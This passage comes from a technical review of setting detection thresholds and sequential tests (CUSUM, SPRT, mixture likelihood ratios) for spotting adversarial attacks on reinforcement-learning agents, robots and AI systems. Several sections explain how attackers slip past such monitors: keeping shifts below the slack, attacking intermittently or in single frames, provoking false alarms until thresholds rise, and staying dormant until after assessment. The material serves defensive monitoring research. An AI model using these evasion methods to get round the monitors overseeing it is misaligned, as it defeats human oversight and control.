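|---|---|---|
| Clean mean | 50% | 37% |
| Three standard deviations above the mean | 0.13% | 1.8% |
| 99th percentile of clean values | 1% | 1% |
| Largest of 1,000 clean values | 0.1% on average | 0.1% on average |
| 1% critical value of a normal distribution | 1% | 3.6% |

Setting the threshold at the clean maximum gives no false alarms on the clean record, but the maximum rises with the length of that record. Collecting more clean data therefore makes the detector less sensitive. For a normal statistic, the largest of 1,000 independent values is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million is 4.9 above it. If an attack raises the statistic by two standard deviations, moving the threshold from 3.2 to 4.9 lowers the TPR from about 11% to 0.2%. False alarms can also still occur on new data. After 10,000 independent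 clean values, the next 1,000 contain a new maximum with probability 1/11.

A critical value derived from theory may not give the intended FPR if the theory's assumptions fail. In Enduro, for example, the chi-squared formula probably did not give Zhang, Sun and colleagues the 5% FPR they intended. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) describe a case in which the formula is valid, where the system is linear and the statistic is the squared forecasting error divided by its clean variance. They also point out that a high threshold lets an attacker make larger changes without an alarm. With normal errors, a reading can lie 2.58 standard deviations from its forecast at an FPR of 1% and 3.29 at an FPR of 0.1%, so cutting false alarms by a factor of ten lets the attacker move each reading 28% further from its forecast.

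Tuning the threshold on labelled attacks uses information that the other rules lack, but it fits the threshold to those attacks. The chosen threshold also depends on how common attacks are in the tuning data. Suppose again that attacks shift a normal statistic by two standard deviations, and that the designer maximises the F1 score, as Tekgul and Marchal did. If half of the tuning cases are attacked, the best threshold is about 0.85 standard deviations above the clean mean, with an FPR of 20%. If one case in 1,000 is attacked, the best threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, with an FPR of 0.1%. A threshold tuned on a balanced test set can therefore produce far too many false alarms when attacks are rare in use.

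*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) presents a detector for robots controlled by a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The attacker places a patterned patch in the image. The detector's statistic measures the difference between the robot's position in the model's visual features and the position implied by its joint sensors. The detector was fitted only to clean images from the model's training data, with no examples of attacks. Without refitting, it separated attacked images from clean ones when the lighting or background changed, with an AUROC of at least 0.905 in every test. However, AUROC does not measure whether a threshold set under the original conditions would keep its false positive rate under the new ones.

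### The likelihood ratio and the direction of the test

The best possible test compares how probable a value is with and without an attack. Let $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ be the probability densities of the statistic on clean and attacked cases. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that if a test flags a case when

$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > k,$$

no other test with the same or a lower FPR has a higher TPR.

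To see why, compare this test, *A*, with any other test *B*. For the values that only *A* flags, each unit of FPR brings more than *k* units of TPR. For the values that only *B* flags, it brings at most *k*. Therefore

$$\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B \ge k\,(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B),$$

and the right-hand side is not negative if *B* has the same or a lower FPR.

If an attack shifts a normally distributed statistic upward by Δ clean standard deviations without changing its spread, the likelihood ratio is $\exp(\Delta x - \Delta^2/2)$, where *x* is the number of clean standard deviations above the clean mean. This ratio grows with *x*, so the best test flags everything above a single cut-off. With Δ = 2 and an FPR of 1%, this one-sided test has a cut-off of 2.33 and a TPR of 37%. A two-sided test with the same FPR has cut-offs at ±2.58 and a TPR of 28%.

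The two-sided test protects against a wrong assumption about the direction of the shift. If an attack lowers the statistic by two standard deviations instead of raising it, the two-sided test still detects 28% of attacked cases, while the one-sided test detects almost none. A designer who is fairly confident about the direction can allow more false alarms on that side. Allowing 0.9% above the mean and 0.1% below it gives a TPR of 36% for upward shifts of this size and 14% for downward ones.

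A single cut-off is not always best, even when attacks raise the statistic. If attacked values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.5, a value of 2 is about 15 times as likely under attack as on a clean run, but a value of 5 is over 100 times as likely on a clean run. The best test would flag a band of values around 2 and pass the most extreme ones. Few designers would trust this rule, because it depends on knowing exactly how attacked values are distributed, and an attacker can change their distribution. If an attack shifts a normal statistic upward without changing its spread, a one-sided cut-off is the best test whatever the size of the shift.

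### The cost rule

The lemma leaves *k* open. To choose it, the designer needs the probability *p* that a case is attacked, the cost $C_{FA}$ of a false alarm and the cost $C_M$ of a missed attack. After seeing *x*, flagging has an expected cost of $C_{FA}$ times the probability that the case is clean, and passing has an expected cost of $C_M$ times the probability that it is attacked. By Bayes' rule, these two probabilities are in the ratio $(1-p)f_0(x)$ to $p\,f_1(x)$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

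$$\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} > \frac{C_{FA}\,(1-p)}{C_M\,p}.$$

Suppose one observation in 1,000 is attacked, a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and attacks shift the statistic by two standard deviations. The right-hand side is 0.999/0.1, or 9.99. The likelihood ratio is $\exp(2x-2)$, so the cut-off is (2 + log 9.99)/2, or about 2.15. The FPR is then 1.6% and the TPR is 44%. The table shows how these results change with the cost of a miss.

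| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cut-off | FPR | TPR | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 0.5% |

In the middle row, the threshold is the best one available even though 97% of alarms are false. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm is worth raising whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 1/101.

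The average cost changes slowly near the best cut-off, so rough estimates are often good enough. If a false alarm counts as 1, the average cost per 1,000 observations is 72 at the best cut-off, 73 at an FPR of 1%, 85 at three standard deviations and 100 with no detector. A designer who picks an FPR of 1% is treating a miss as about 70 times as bad as a false alarm, and it is worth checking whether that ratio is roughly right.

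The attack probability is harder to estimate than the costs. Engineers can measure how often sensors fail, but attackers choose when to attack and may attack more often when they expect to succeed. They also choose the shift Δ. Most designers fix the FPR instead, perhaps because they then don't have to state these quantities, but the resulting threshold still implies a judgement about them.

### Many tests and few attacks

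False alarms add up over a run. At a false positive rate of 1% per step, 1,000 independent clean steps produce ten false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%.

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a run below 5%, the designer can divide the 5% among the steps. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the chances at each step, even if the steps are dependent, so an FPR of 0.005% per step is enough. In the normal example, this raises the cut-off to 3.89 and lowers the TPR to 2.9% per step. If the steps are independent, a persistent attack still triggers an alarm after 34 steps on average. An attack on one well-chosen frame, however, goes undetected 97% of the time. Sequential tests, which add up evidence over time, usually detect persistent attacks sooner at the same rate of false alarms.

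When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has a low FPR. Suppose one observation in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. Among a million observations, 100 are attacked, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. So just under 1% of the 10,098 alarms are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%.

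*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same calculation for computer networks. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need an FPR of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore alarms if most were false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless.

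A second check can also reduce unnecessary responses to false alarms. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) describes DeLorean, a system that adds such a check to drones and rovers. When the detector raises an alarm, DeLorean examines the errors in the vehicle's estimated position, speed and orientation to work out which sensors are under attack, and it starts recovery only if it finds one. The check had a TPR of 96% and an FPR of 5%, and it led to a quarter as many unnecessary recoveries as three other diagnosis methods. If these rates applied to the example above and the two checks made independent errors on clean data, the share of alarms that are true would rise from 1% to 16%. A fault that affects both checks would reduce the benefit.

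The calculation for single observations can also be too pessimistic, because attacks often come in long stretches. If one episode in 10,000 is attacked at each of its 1,000 steps, that episode produces about 990 alarms, while a clean one produces about ten. An operator who investigates only episodes with more than 100 alarms would then investigate almost no clean episodes, as long as false alarms in them are not strongly clustered.

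### How the response changes the threshold

The cost rule above assumes that a true alarm prevents all the damage. In practice the response to an alarm may prevent only part of it, so $C_M$ should be the loss that the response averts, and $C_{FA}$ the cost of responding when there is no attack. The next table applies this to four responses, with the same attack probability of 0.001 and shift of two standard deviations. The costs are invented and scaled so that an attacked observation does 100 units of damage if nobody responds.

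| Response | Cost if clean | Loss averted if attacked | Cut-off | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm for later | 0.01 | 5 | 1.35 | 8.9% | 74% |
| Clean the observation | 0.1 | 80 | 1.11 | 13% | 81% |
| Switch to a safe controller | 1 | 90 | 2.20 | 1.4% | 42% |
| Stop | 20 | 100 | 3.65 | 0.013% | 5% |

Logging costs almost nothing, but it also averts little of the damage, so its cut-off is not the lowest here. Stopping averts the most damage but still has by far the highest cut-off. An operator with all four responses available does best with several thresholds. With these costs, the agent should start acting on a cleaned observation at a threshold of 1.11, switch to the safe controller at 3.25 and stop only at 4.77, because a stronger response is worthwhile only when the extra damage it is expected to avert outweighs its extra cost.

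A threshold that suits one response to an alarm can be useless with another. Majadas and colleagues' detector stops the agent at the first alarm, because a single attack may be disastrous in a safety-critical task. But its threshold causes so many false alarms that in most tasks the agent would stop after about two clean steps. They suggest choosing the threshold from the ROC curve for tasks that are not safety-critical, but a safety-critical system also has to be able to run. Tekgul and Marchal's AD³ raises the same issue because it responds to an alarm by suspending the game, so a false alarm ends the game.

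During training, a false alarm may do no more than waste some data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues remove a trajectory from the training data if the detector flags half of its states. Wrongly removing a trajectory loses information but puts nothing at risk, at least while such mistakes are rare and do not systematically remove one kind of situation.

The consequences of switching to a safe controller are harder to estimate, because the switch can do harm even when the alarm is correct. Dash and colleagues attacked a drone's satellite positioning and accelerometer, and let an existing recovery method take over. This method ignores all sensors after an alarm and relies on the vehicle's recorded past states. During take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. When the attack came during landing, the drone took about 20 seconds longer than planned and came down 15 metres from its target.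 A false alarm would presumably lead to similar manoeuvres. Isolating only the affected sensors preserves feedback from the others and makes the response less disruptive, which justifies a lower threshold.

### Detecting and denoising

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) designed a defence that lets the agent keep acting after an alarm. When the detector flags an observation, a second network, the denoiser, estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on the estimate. Otherwise the policy receives the observation unchanged. The policy needs no retraining.

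Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders, which compress a sequence of observations into a random code and then reconstruct the sequence from it. The detector learns to reproduce clean sequences. Its test statistic is the largest difference in any coordinate between the received observation $o_t$ and the reconstruction $o'_t$, and it raises an alarm when

$$\|o_t - o'_t\|_\infty > C.$$

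The denoiser learns to recover true observations from altered ones. Xiong and colleagues trained it on recordings of at least 10,000 clean runs of 1,000 steps for each robot, which they then altered with two kinds of attack. Because they altered recordings, they could train the defence without making any robot fall over under attack.

They tuned the threshold *C* on labelled attacks, first to bring the share of missed attacks close to zero and then to maximize the F1 score. Tuning in this order assumes that a miss is far worse than a false alarm, which makes sense if a false alarm only replaces a correct observation with a good estimate of it.

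The tests used five simulated robots, each with one policy trained with PPO and one with TD3. Four attacks altered observations at moments when the agent's predicted future reward was low. The "opposite" attack pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its normal one. The Q-function attack searches for the action with the lowest estimated return. The "optimal" attack uses a trained attacker, and the "enchanting" attack steers the agent along a planned sequence of bad actions. The denoiser was trained only on the opposite and Q-function attacks.

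On clean runs, the detector classified at least 95% of observations correctly for every agent. A false positive rate of 5% would be too high for a detector that stops the robot, because the first false alarm would come after 20 steps on average if the steps were independent. With denoising as the response, the agents kept between 91% and 100% of their normal reward. The largest loss was about 880 points, for the TD3 agent controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. If false alarms caused this loss, each one reduced the reward by roughly 18 points or more, nearly two steps' worth, since there were at most 50 false alarms per 1,000 steps on average.

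The PPO agent controlling the one-legged Hopper had the most false alarms under attack. Its F1 score was 0.82 under the opposite attack, with a miss rate of 0.00, so about 30% of the alarms were false. Under the optimal attack, the F1 score was 0.88 and the miss rate 0.01. In all other cases, the F1 score was above 0.94 and the miss rate below 0.04.

The next table shows one agent for each robot, under the attack that left it with the lowest reward despite the defence.

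| Agent | Attack | Reward without defence | Reward with defence | Reward with defence, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | Optimal | 1,017 | 8,174 | 8,935 |
| Hopper, PPO | Opposite | 271 | 2,615 | 3,201 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | Q-function | 454 | 4,042 | 5,438 |
| Walker2d, PPO | Optimal | −38 | 1,393 | 3,980 |
| Ant, PPO | Q-function | −157 | 1,042 | 5,538 |

The defence performed poorly on Walker2d and Ant even though the detector missed fewer than 4% of the attacked observations. On Ant, it recovered only about a fifth of the reward lost to the Q-function attack. A lower threshold could hardly help, because the detector already sent nearly every attacked observation to the denoiser. The denoiser is probably the weak point, although it was trained on this kind of attack. In the cost rule, this means that a true alarm averted much less loss here than the attack caused.

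Xiong and colleagues compared their defence with ATLA, which trains the policy itself against a learned attacker. Under attack, agents with their defence had a higher average reward than ATLA agents in six of ten cases, and a higher worst-case reward in five. Without an attacker, they did better in nine of ten. A defence that intervenes only after an alarm has this advantage over robust training when there is no attacker, as long as false alarms reduce the reward only slightly.

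Wang and colleagues' 2026 defence for robots applies the same idea to camera images. After an alarm, it hides the parts of the image that contribute most to the discrepancy, a few at a time, until the statistic falls below the threshold or the hidden area reaches a limit. The threshold therefore also controls how much of the image is hidden. Without an attack, the defence changed the success rate by at most three percentage points for each of two models on each of four sets of simulated tasks. On these sets, one patch attack reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 53–78% to zero, and the defence restored it to 45–75%. A real robot arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with a patch. With the defence, the detector caught the attack in all 20 trials and the arm succeeded in 16.

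### Attackers who want false alarms

If the response to an alarm is disruptive, an attacker can also do harm by setting off the alarm. An attacker who wants a robot to stop can push the test statistic over the threshold without misleading the policy, and for many statistics a burst of crude noise would be enough. A high threshold offers little protection, because this attacker has no reason to keep the disturbance small. The cost rule should not count stopping as a loss averted if the attacker wants the robot to stop. Dash and colleagues warn that a drone that lands whenever it detects an attack may come down in a dangerous place or fall into the attackers' hands.

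An attacker can also cause false alarms with small changes. If an attacker raises the statistic on harmless observations by one standard deviation, a one-sided test with an FPR of 1% flags 9% of them. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this attack on automated network defences, where the attacker alters harmless data so that the defence responds with disruptive action. The paper proposes a gate, an additional condition that must hold before the defence takes such action. On ordinary data, a gate cannot increase the rate of unnecessary disruption because it can only withhold a response. According to the paper, this guarantee does not hold when an attacker manipulates the data.

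An attacker can also provoke alarms to prepare for a later attack. Axelsson mentions the old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when the staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly trigger a robot's detector until the operator raises its threshold or switches it off. If the operator treats the provoked alarms as false and adds the observations that triggered them to the clean data, a threshold set at a percentile of that data rises without anyone deciding to change it.

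A gate works best when it depends on something the attacker cannot reach, such as the joint sensors in Wang and colleagues' robots. An attacker who controls only the camera image can still trigger the camera alarm, but cannot make the joint sensors report a fault. The operator could therefore mask the image whenever the camera statistic raises an alarm, but stop the robot only if there is also a second, independent sign of trouble. Some attacks that justify stopping the robot will then go on for longer.

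## Combining evidence over many time steps

A threshold applied to each step separately can miss an attack for a long time if every deviation is small. Take the vehicle whose reported position drifts away from its true one by 1 centimetre per step. Suppose the one-step prediction error on clean runs is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The drift raises the mean error to 1 centimetre, a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. A threshold with one false alarm per 1,000 clean steps lies 3.09 standard deviations above the clean mean, and the error exceeds it on only 0.48% of attacked steps. The first true alarm therefore comes after about 208 steps on average, when the vehicle is about two metres from its reported position.

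Adding up the errors reveals the drift much sooner. After *n* steps the attack has added 0.5*n* standard deviations to the sum, while independent random errors give the sum a standard deviation of only √*n*. The shift is as large as the noise after 4 steps, three times as large after 36 and five times as large after 100.

This works well only if the detector keeps the sign of each error. If it records only the size, positive and negative errors no longer cancel on clean runs, and the same drift shifts the statistic by about 0.16 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

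### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

A designer who fixes the number of steps in advance will often wait longer than necessary. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a review of the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, start from the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. It stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The evidence from one step is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio,

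$$Z_t = \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)},$$

where $f_0$ again refers to clean steps and $f_1$ to attacked ones. The test adds up these values. It decides for an attack when the sum reaches an upper threshold, decides that the run is clean when the sum reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation.

If the statistic is normal and the attack shifts its mean by 0.5 standard deviations, then $Z_t = 0.5x_t - 0.125$, where $x_t$ is measured in standard deviations from the clean mean. $Z_t$ averages −0.125 on clean steps and +0.125 on attacked steps. The average on attacked steps is the KL divergence from the attacked distribution to the clean one.

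Suppose the designer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. Wald's approximations give thresholds of log(0.95/0.01), or 4.55, and log(0.05/0.99), or −2.99. The test then takes about 33 steps on average under attack and 23 on a clean run, while a test with a fixed number of steps needs 64 for the same error rates. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same or lower error rates takes fewer steps on average in either case, if the observations are independent and identically distributed.

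The SPRT assumes the run is either clean throughout or attacked throughout, but an attacker can start at any time. If the detector ignored the lower threshold and kept adding, the sum would be around −50 after 400 clean steps. If an attack began then, the sum would take another 400 steps to return to zero.

### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which never lets the sum fall below zero:

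$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold *a*. The reset discards clean history that would otherwise offset evidence of a later attack. $W_t$ equals the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting times of the attack, where zero corresponds to no attack so far.

For a normal statistic with a shift of δ standard deviations, dividing everything by δ gives a form that is easier to use:

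$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad k = \delta/2.$$

The slack term *k* is the amount by which a score must exceed the clean mean before it counts as evidence of an attack. With δ = 0.5, the slack is 0.25, so the sum tends to fall by 0.25 per clean step and rise by 0.25 per attacked step. The example below shows the sum over five steps.

| Step | Score $x_t$ | Score minus slack | Sum before the reset | CUSUM $g_t$ |
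|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.85 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

None of these scores is unusual, but if they continued to average 0.5, the sum would pass a threshold of 8.6 (a suitable value for this example) after about 30 more steps. The last reset, here at step 2, is also an estimate of when the attack began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the last reset to find where an attacker's text begins in a prompt to a language model, based on the model's uncertainty about each word fragment.

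That detector sets the slack to zero. *SafeDream* (2026), which adds up risk scores over the turns of a conversation, subtracts only the average clean score, so it has no slack either. Omitting slack may do little harm in short texts and conversations, but it would be a poor choice for a long run. Without slack, the sum on clean data has no tendency to return to zero and tends to move further away over time. Keeping false alarms at one per 1,000 steps would require raising the threshold in the example from 8.6 to about 30, which would increase the average delay from 31 steps to 61.

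### Run length, delay and Lorden's result

Designers compare such tests by two averages. The first is the average run length to false alarm, which is the expected number of steps before the first alarm when there is no attack. For a single-step test on independent data, it is 1 divided by the FPR per step. The second is the expected detection delay, which depends on when the attack starts and on the observations before then. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) distinguishes two ways of handling this dependence. Lorden took the worst case over both the starting time and the earlier observations. Moshe Pollak averaged over the earlier observations and counted only runs with no false alarm before the attack.

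Lorden proved in 1971 that when the required run length γ is large, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)},$$

and that CUSUM achieves it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition. Each attacked step supplies evidence equal to the KL divergence on average, and the detector has to collect log γ of it before it can afford to raise an alarm.

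The threshold log γ comes from treating CUSUM as a collection of SPRTs, with a new one starting at every step and each having only an upper threshold at log γ. On clean data, each test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever reaching its threshold. Lorden showed that the first alarm from any of them then takes at least γ steps on average. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ, if the designer sets the threshold so that the average time to a false alarm is exactly γ steps.

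In the vehicle example, the KL divergence is 0.125 per step. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the formula gives log(1,000)/0.125, or about 55 steps, compared with 208 for the single-step test.

The formula is a first-order approximation, and here it overstates CUSUM's delay. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives bounds that hold for any run length. With a threshold of log(1,000), they guarantee a run length of at least 1,000 steps and a delay of at most 67. But a closer approximation by David Siegmund gives a run length of about 14,000 steps at that threshold. Lowering the threshold until the run length is 1,000 reduces the delay to about 31 steps. The next table shows the same comparison for other shifts, with a CUSUM designed for each one.

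| Shift, in standard deviations | Single-step test | CUSUM, first-order formula | CUSUM, closer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 443 | 221 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 208 | 55 | 31 |
| 1 | 55 | 14 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Accumulating evidence over many steps matters most when each step carries little information. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, each word fragment supplies about 3.5 units of evidence, 28 times as much as a step in the vehicle example, so almost any sensible test needs only two or three fragments.

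With a run length of 1,000 steps, close to 40% of clean 500-step episodes contain a false alarm. Reducing this to about 5% requires a run length of 10,000 steps. At that run length, the single-step test needs about 1,550 steps to detect the drift, while CUSUM needs 49 (74 by the first-order formula). CUSUM's delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so strict limits on false alarms lengthen it much less than they lengthen the single-step test's delay.

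### Attacks that do not fit the assumptions

These figures apply when the designer knows the size of the shift, the steps are independent, and the attack continues until the alarm.

The first assumption is the least troublesome. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5 detects a shift of 1 after about 12 steps and a shift of 0.25 after about 95, not much later than tests designed for those shifts. But if the shift is smaller than the slack, the sum tends to fall even under attack, and only a chance run of noise triggers the alarm. For a shift of 0.1, the average delay is about 330 steps. Lorden also analysed a version that maximises the likelihood ratio over both the size of the shift and its starting time. It achieves the first-order optimum for every shift in the range considered, but needs more computation. Later versions by Lorden and Pollak estimate the shift from earlier observations, which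 is simpler.

An attacker can exploit the slack in the same way by attacking intermittently, because the sum rises steadily only if the average shift, including the unattacked steps, exceeds *k*. The next table shows results for the same detectors, designed for a shift of 0.5, against different attacks.

| Attack | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, single-step test |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.5 at every step | 31 | 208 |
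| Shift of 0.5 at every second step | 95 | 345 |
| Shift of 0.5 at every fourth step | about 250 | 513 |
| Shift that grows by 0.01 per step | 50 to 60 | 100 |

CUSUM is still faster in every row, but the attacker alters more observations before the alarm, about 64 instead of 31 when attacking every fourth step. A slowly growing attack is easier to catch because the sum starts to rise when the shift passes the slack at step 25, and then rises faster and faster. An attacker can avoid this by no longer increasing the shift once it is just below the slack.

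CUSUM can be much worse than a single-step threshold at detecting a brief attack. If an attacker alters one observation and shifts its score by four standard deviations, the single-step test detects it 82% of the time, while CUSUM detects it less than 10% of the time because one such score adds only 3.75 on average towards a threshold of 8.6. An attacker who needs only one bad action will therefore prefer an isolated change to a sustained one. Mittag and colleagues likewise describe CUSUM as suited to sustained shifts and less effective for isolated anomalies.

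Halving the false alarm rate of each test offsets the extra false alarms from running both, and detection gets only slightly worse. With a single-step FPR of 0.05% and a CUSUM run length of 2,000, the combined run length is still about 1,000. The single-step test detects 76% of the one-step attacks instead of 82%, and CUSUM takes 36 steps instead of 31 to detect the persistent drift.

Averaging over a window or over the whole episode is a common alternative to CUSUM, but clean steps from before the attack dilute the average. Suppose an alarm requires the average to lie three standard errors above the clean mean. An attack with a shift of 0.5 that starts at the first step reaches this level after about 36 steps, while one that starts after 100 clean steps takes about 81 steps from its start. Kazari and colleagues found this effect in the larger of their StarCraft II battles when they started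 the attacks at random times in the first half of the episode. Direct control of the victim's actions lowered the normality score at once, but averaging made the drop harder to detect, which increased the delay. A short window limits the dilution, but its average is noisier, so keeping the FPR at 1% requires a more extreme threshold. Kazari and colleagues found that this also led to long delays. AD³, whose alarms depend on a window of steps, has the same trade-off.

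Combining scores over time does not help, whatever the method, if the attack does not shift them. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in the game Freeway, CUSUM gave the same results as a rule requiring three unusual steps in a row, and that both missed several small-budget attacks.

### Correlated scores

Correlation between steps harms CUSUM more than it harms a single-step test. A single-step test's false alarms cluster when scores are correlated, but its FPR per step doesn't change. In CUSUM, a large clean score tends to be followed by others, and they all add to the sum. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation halves with every further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be for independent scores. The run length in the vehicle example then falls from 1,000 steps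 to fewer than 100.

The designer can correct the threshold by applying the conformal rule for whole episodes to the largest CUSUM value in each clean episode. Alternatively, the designer can remove the predictable part of each score before adding it. With a correlation of 0.5, the detector subtracts half of the previous score. The remaining scores are independent, but the subtraction also halves any constant shift, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations of the original scores becomes 0.29 standard deviations of the new scores.

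Neither method recovers the information lost to correlation. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's bound to dependent data in 1998, replacing the KL divergence with the long-run average evidence per step. In this example that average is a third of 0.125, so the first-order delay triples from 55 steps to 166.

### Tests that are valid at every step

CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but a long enough clean run is certain to produce one. For a run of limited length, an operator may prefer to limit the probability of any false alarm, however often the detector checks the evidence. Repeating an ordinary test does not provide this limit. If the detector tests the average of all scores so far at the 1% level after every step, it will eventually reject the null hypothesis on clean data.

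Ville's inequality does provide it. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money, cannot go into debt, and bets against the hypothesis that the run is clean, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if that hypothesis is true. The inequality limits the probability that the gambler's wealth $M_t$ ever reaches 1/α:

$$P\Big(\max_t M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler stops if their wealth reaches 1/α. Their expected wealth under this rule is at most 1, since no strategy makes money on average at such odds. If they reach 1/α with probability *p*, their expected wealth is at least *p*/α, so *p* cannot exceed α.

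The running product of likelihood ratios is such a wealth process, because each ratio $f_1(x)/f_0(x)$ averages exactly 1 on clean data. A detector that raises an alarm when the product reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising one on clean data. This detector is the SPRT with only its upper threshold, and this bound justifies the claim about 1/γ in Lorden's argument.

If the designer does not know the size of the shift, the detector can average the likelihood ratios for several possible sizes. Ville's inequality applies unchanged to this average, which is called a mixture likelihood ratio. With *m* equally weighted alternatives, the mixture reaches 1/α by the time the largest individual ratio reaches *m*/α, so the log-likelihood ratio of the best alternative needs to be at most log *m* higher than if it were tested alone.

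### How much harm can pass without an alarm

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, applies a mixture test to attackers who stay inactive until a system has passed its safety assessment. An inactive attacker looks the same as no attacker, so even a better test before deployment cannot detect one, and monitoring has to continue afterwards.

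Singh's monitor counts bad events, such as a robot coming too close to another, over at most *H* tasks. Let $K_t$ be the number of tasks with a bad event among the first *t*, and let $p_0$ be a reference rate that the designer considers acceptable. The monitor averages the likelihood ratios for *H* higher rates $r_j$, evenly spaced between $p_0$ and 1:

$$M_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{r_j^{K_t}\,(1-r_j)^{t-K_t}}{p_0^{K_t}\,(1-p_0)^{t-K_t}}.$$

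It stops the system permanently when $M_t$ reaches 1/α. If the probability of a bad event, given the past, never exceeds $p_0$, the chance of a false alarm during the whole deployment is at most α.

This guarantee allows tasks to be dependent, as long as the probability of a bad event stays below $p_0$ after every possible history. Suppose the bad events were steps flagged by a single-step detector. If a clean step were flagged 1% of the time overall but half the time after another false alarm, $p_0$ would have to be at least 0.5. Singh counts whole tasks instead, which makes the condition easier to meet.

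The second part of the result limits the harm. Let *T* be the task at which the monitor stops the system, or *H* if it never does. For *H* of at least 8, every sequence of outcomes satisfies

$$K_T - p_0 T \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\log\frac{H}{\alpha} + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1.$$

The bound holds even if the attacker sees the current value of $M_t$. As long as there is no alarm, all *H* likelihood ratios are below *H*/α, including the one for the rate closest to the observed rate. This keeps the KL divergence between the observed rate and $p_0$ small, so the two rates are close. The final 1 in the bound accounts for the event that triggers the alarm.

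In one of Singh's simulated robot tasks, the reference rate $p_0$ is 0.225 and α is 0.05. Over 100 tasks, the reference rate would produce 22.5 bad events, and the bound permits up to 21.6 more. Over 10,000 tasks, it would produce 2,250, and the bound permits up to 257 more. The permitted excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so it becomes a smaller share of all tasks even as it increases.

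Singh also computed the expected excess of bad events under the best possible attacker. It is 13.7 over 100 tasks and 19.8 over 200, so it grows roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. A monitor with a single alternative rate of 0.88 allows an expected excess of 35.2 over 100 tasks. Each bad event adds 1.36 to this monitor's log-likelihood ratio and each safe task subtracts 1.87, so the ratio falls on average if the attacker keeps the rate of bad events below 58%. The slack term in CUSUM creates the same weakness. With this monitor, the excess grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

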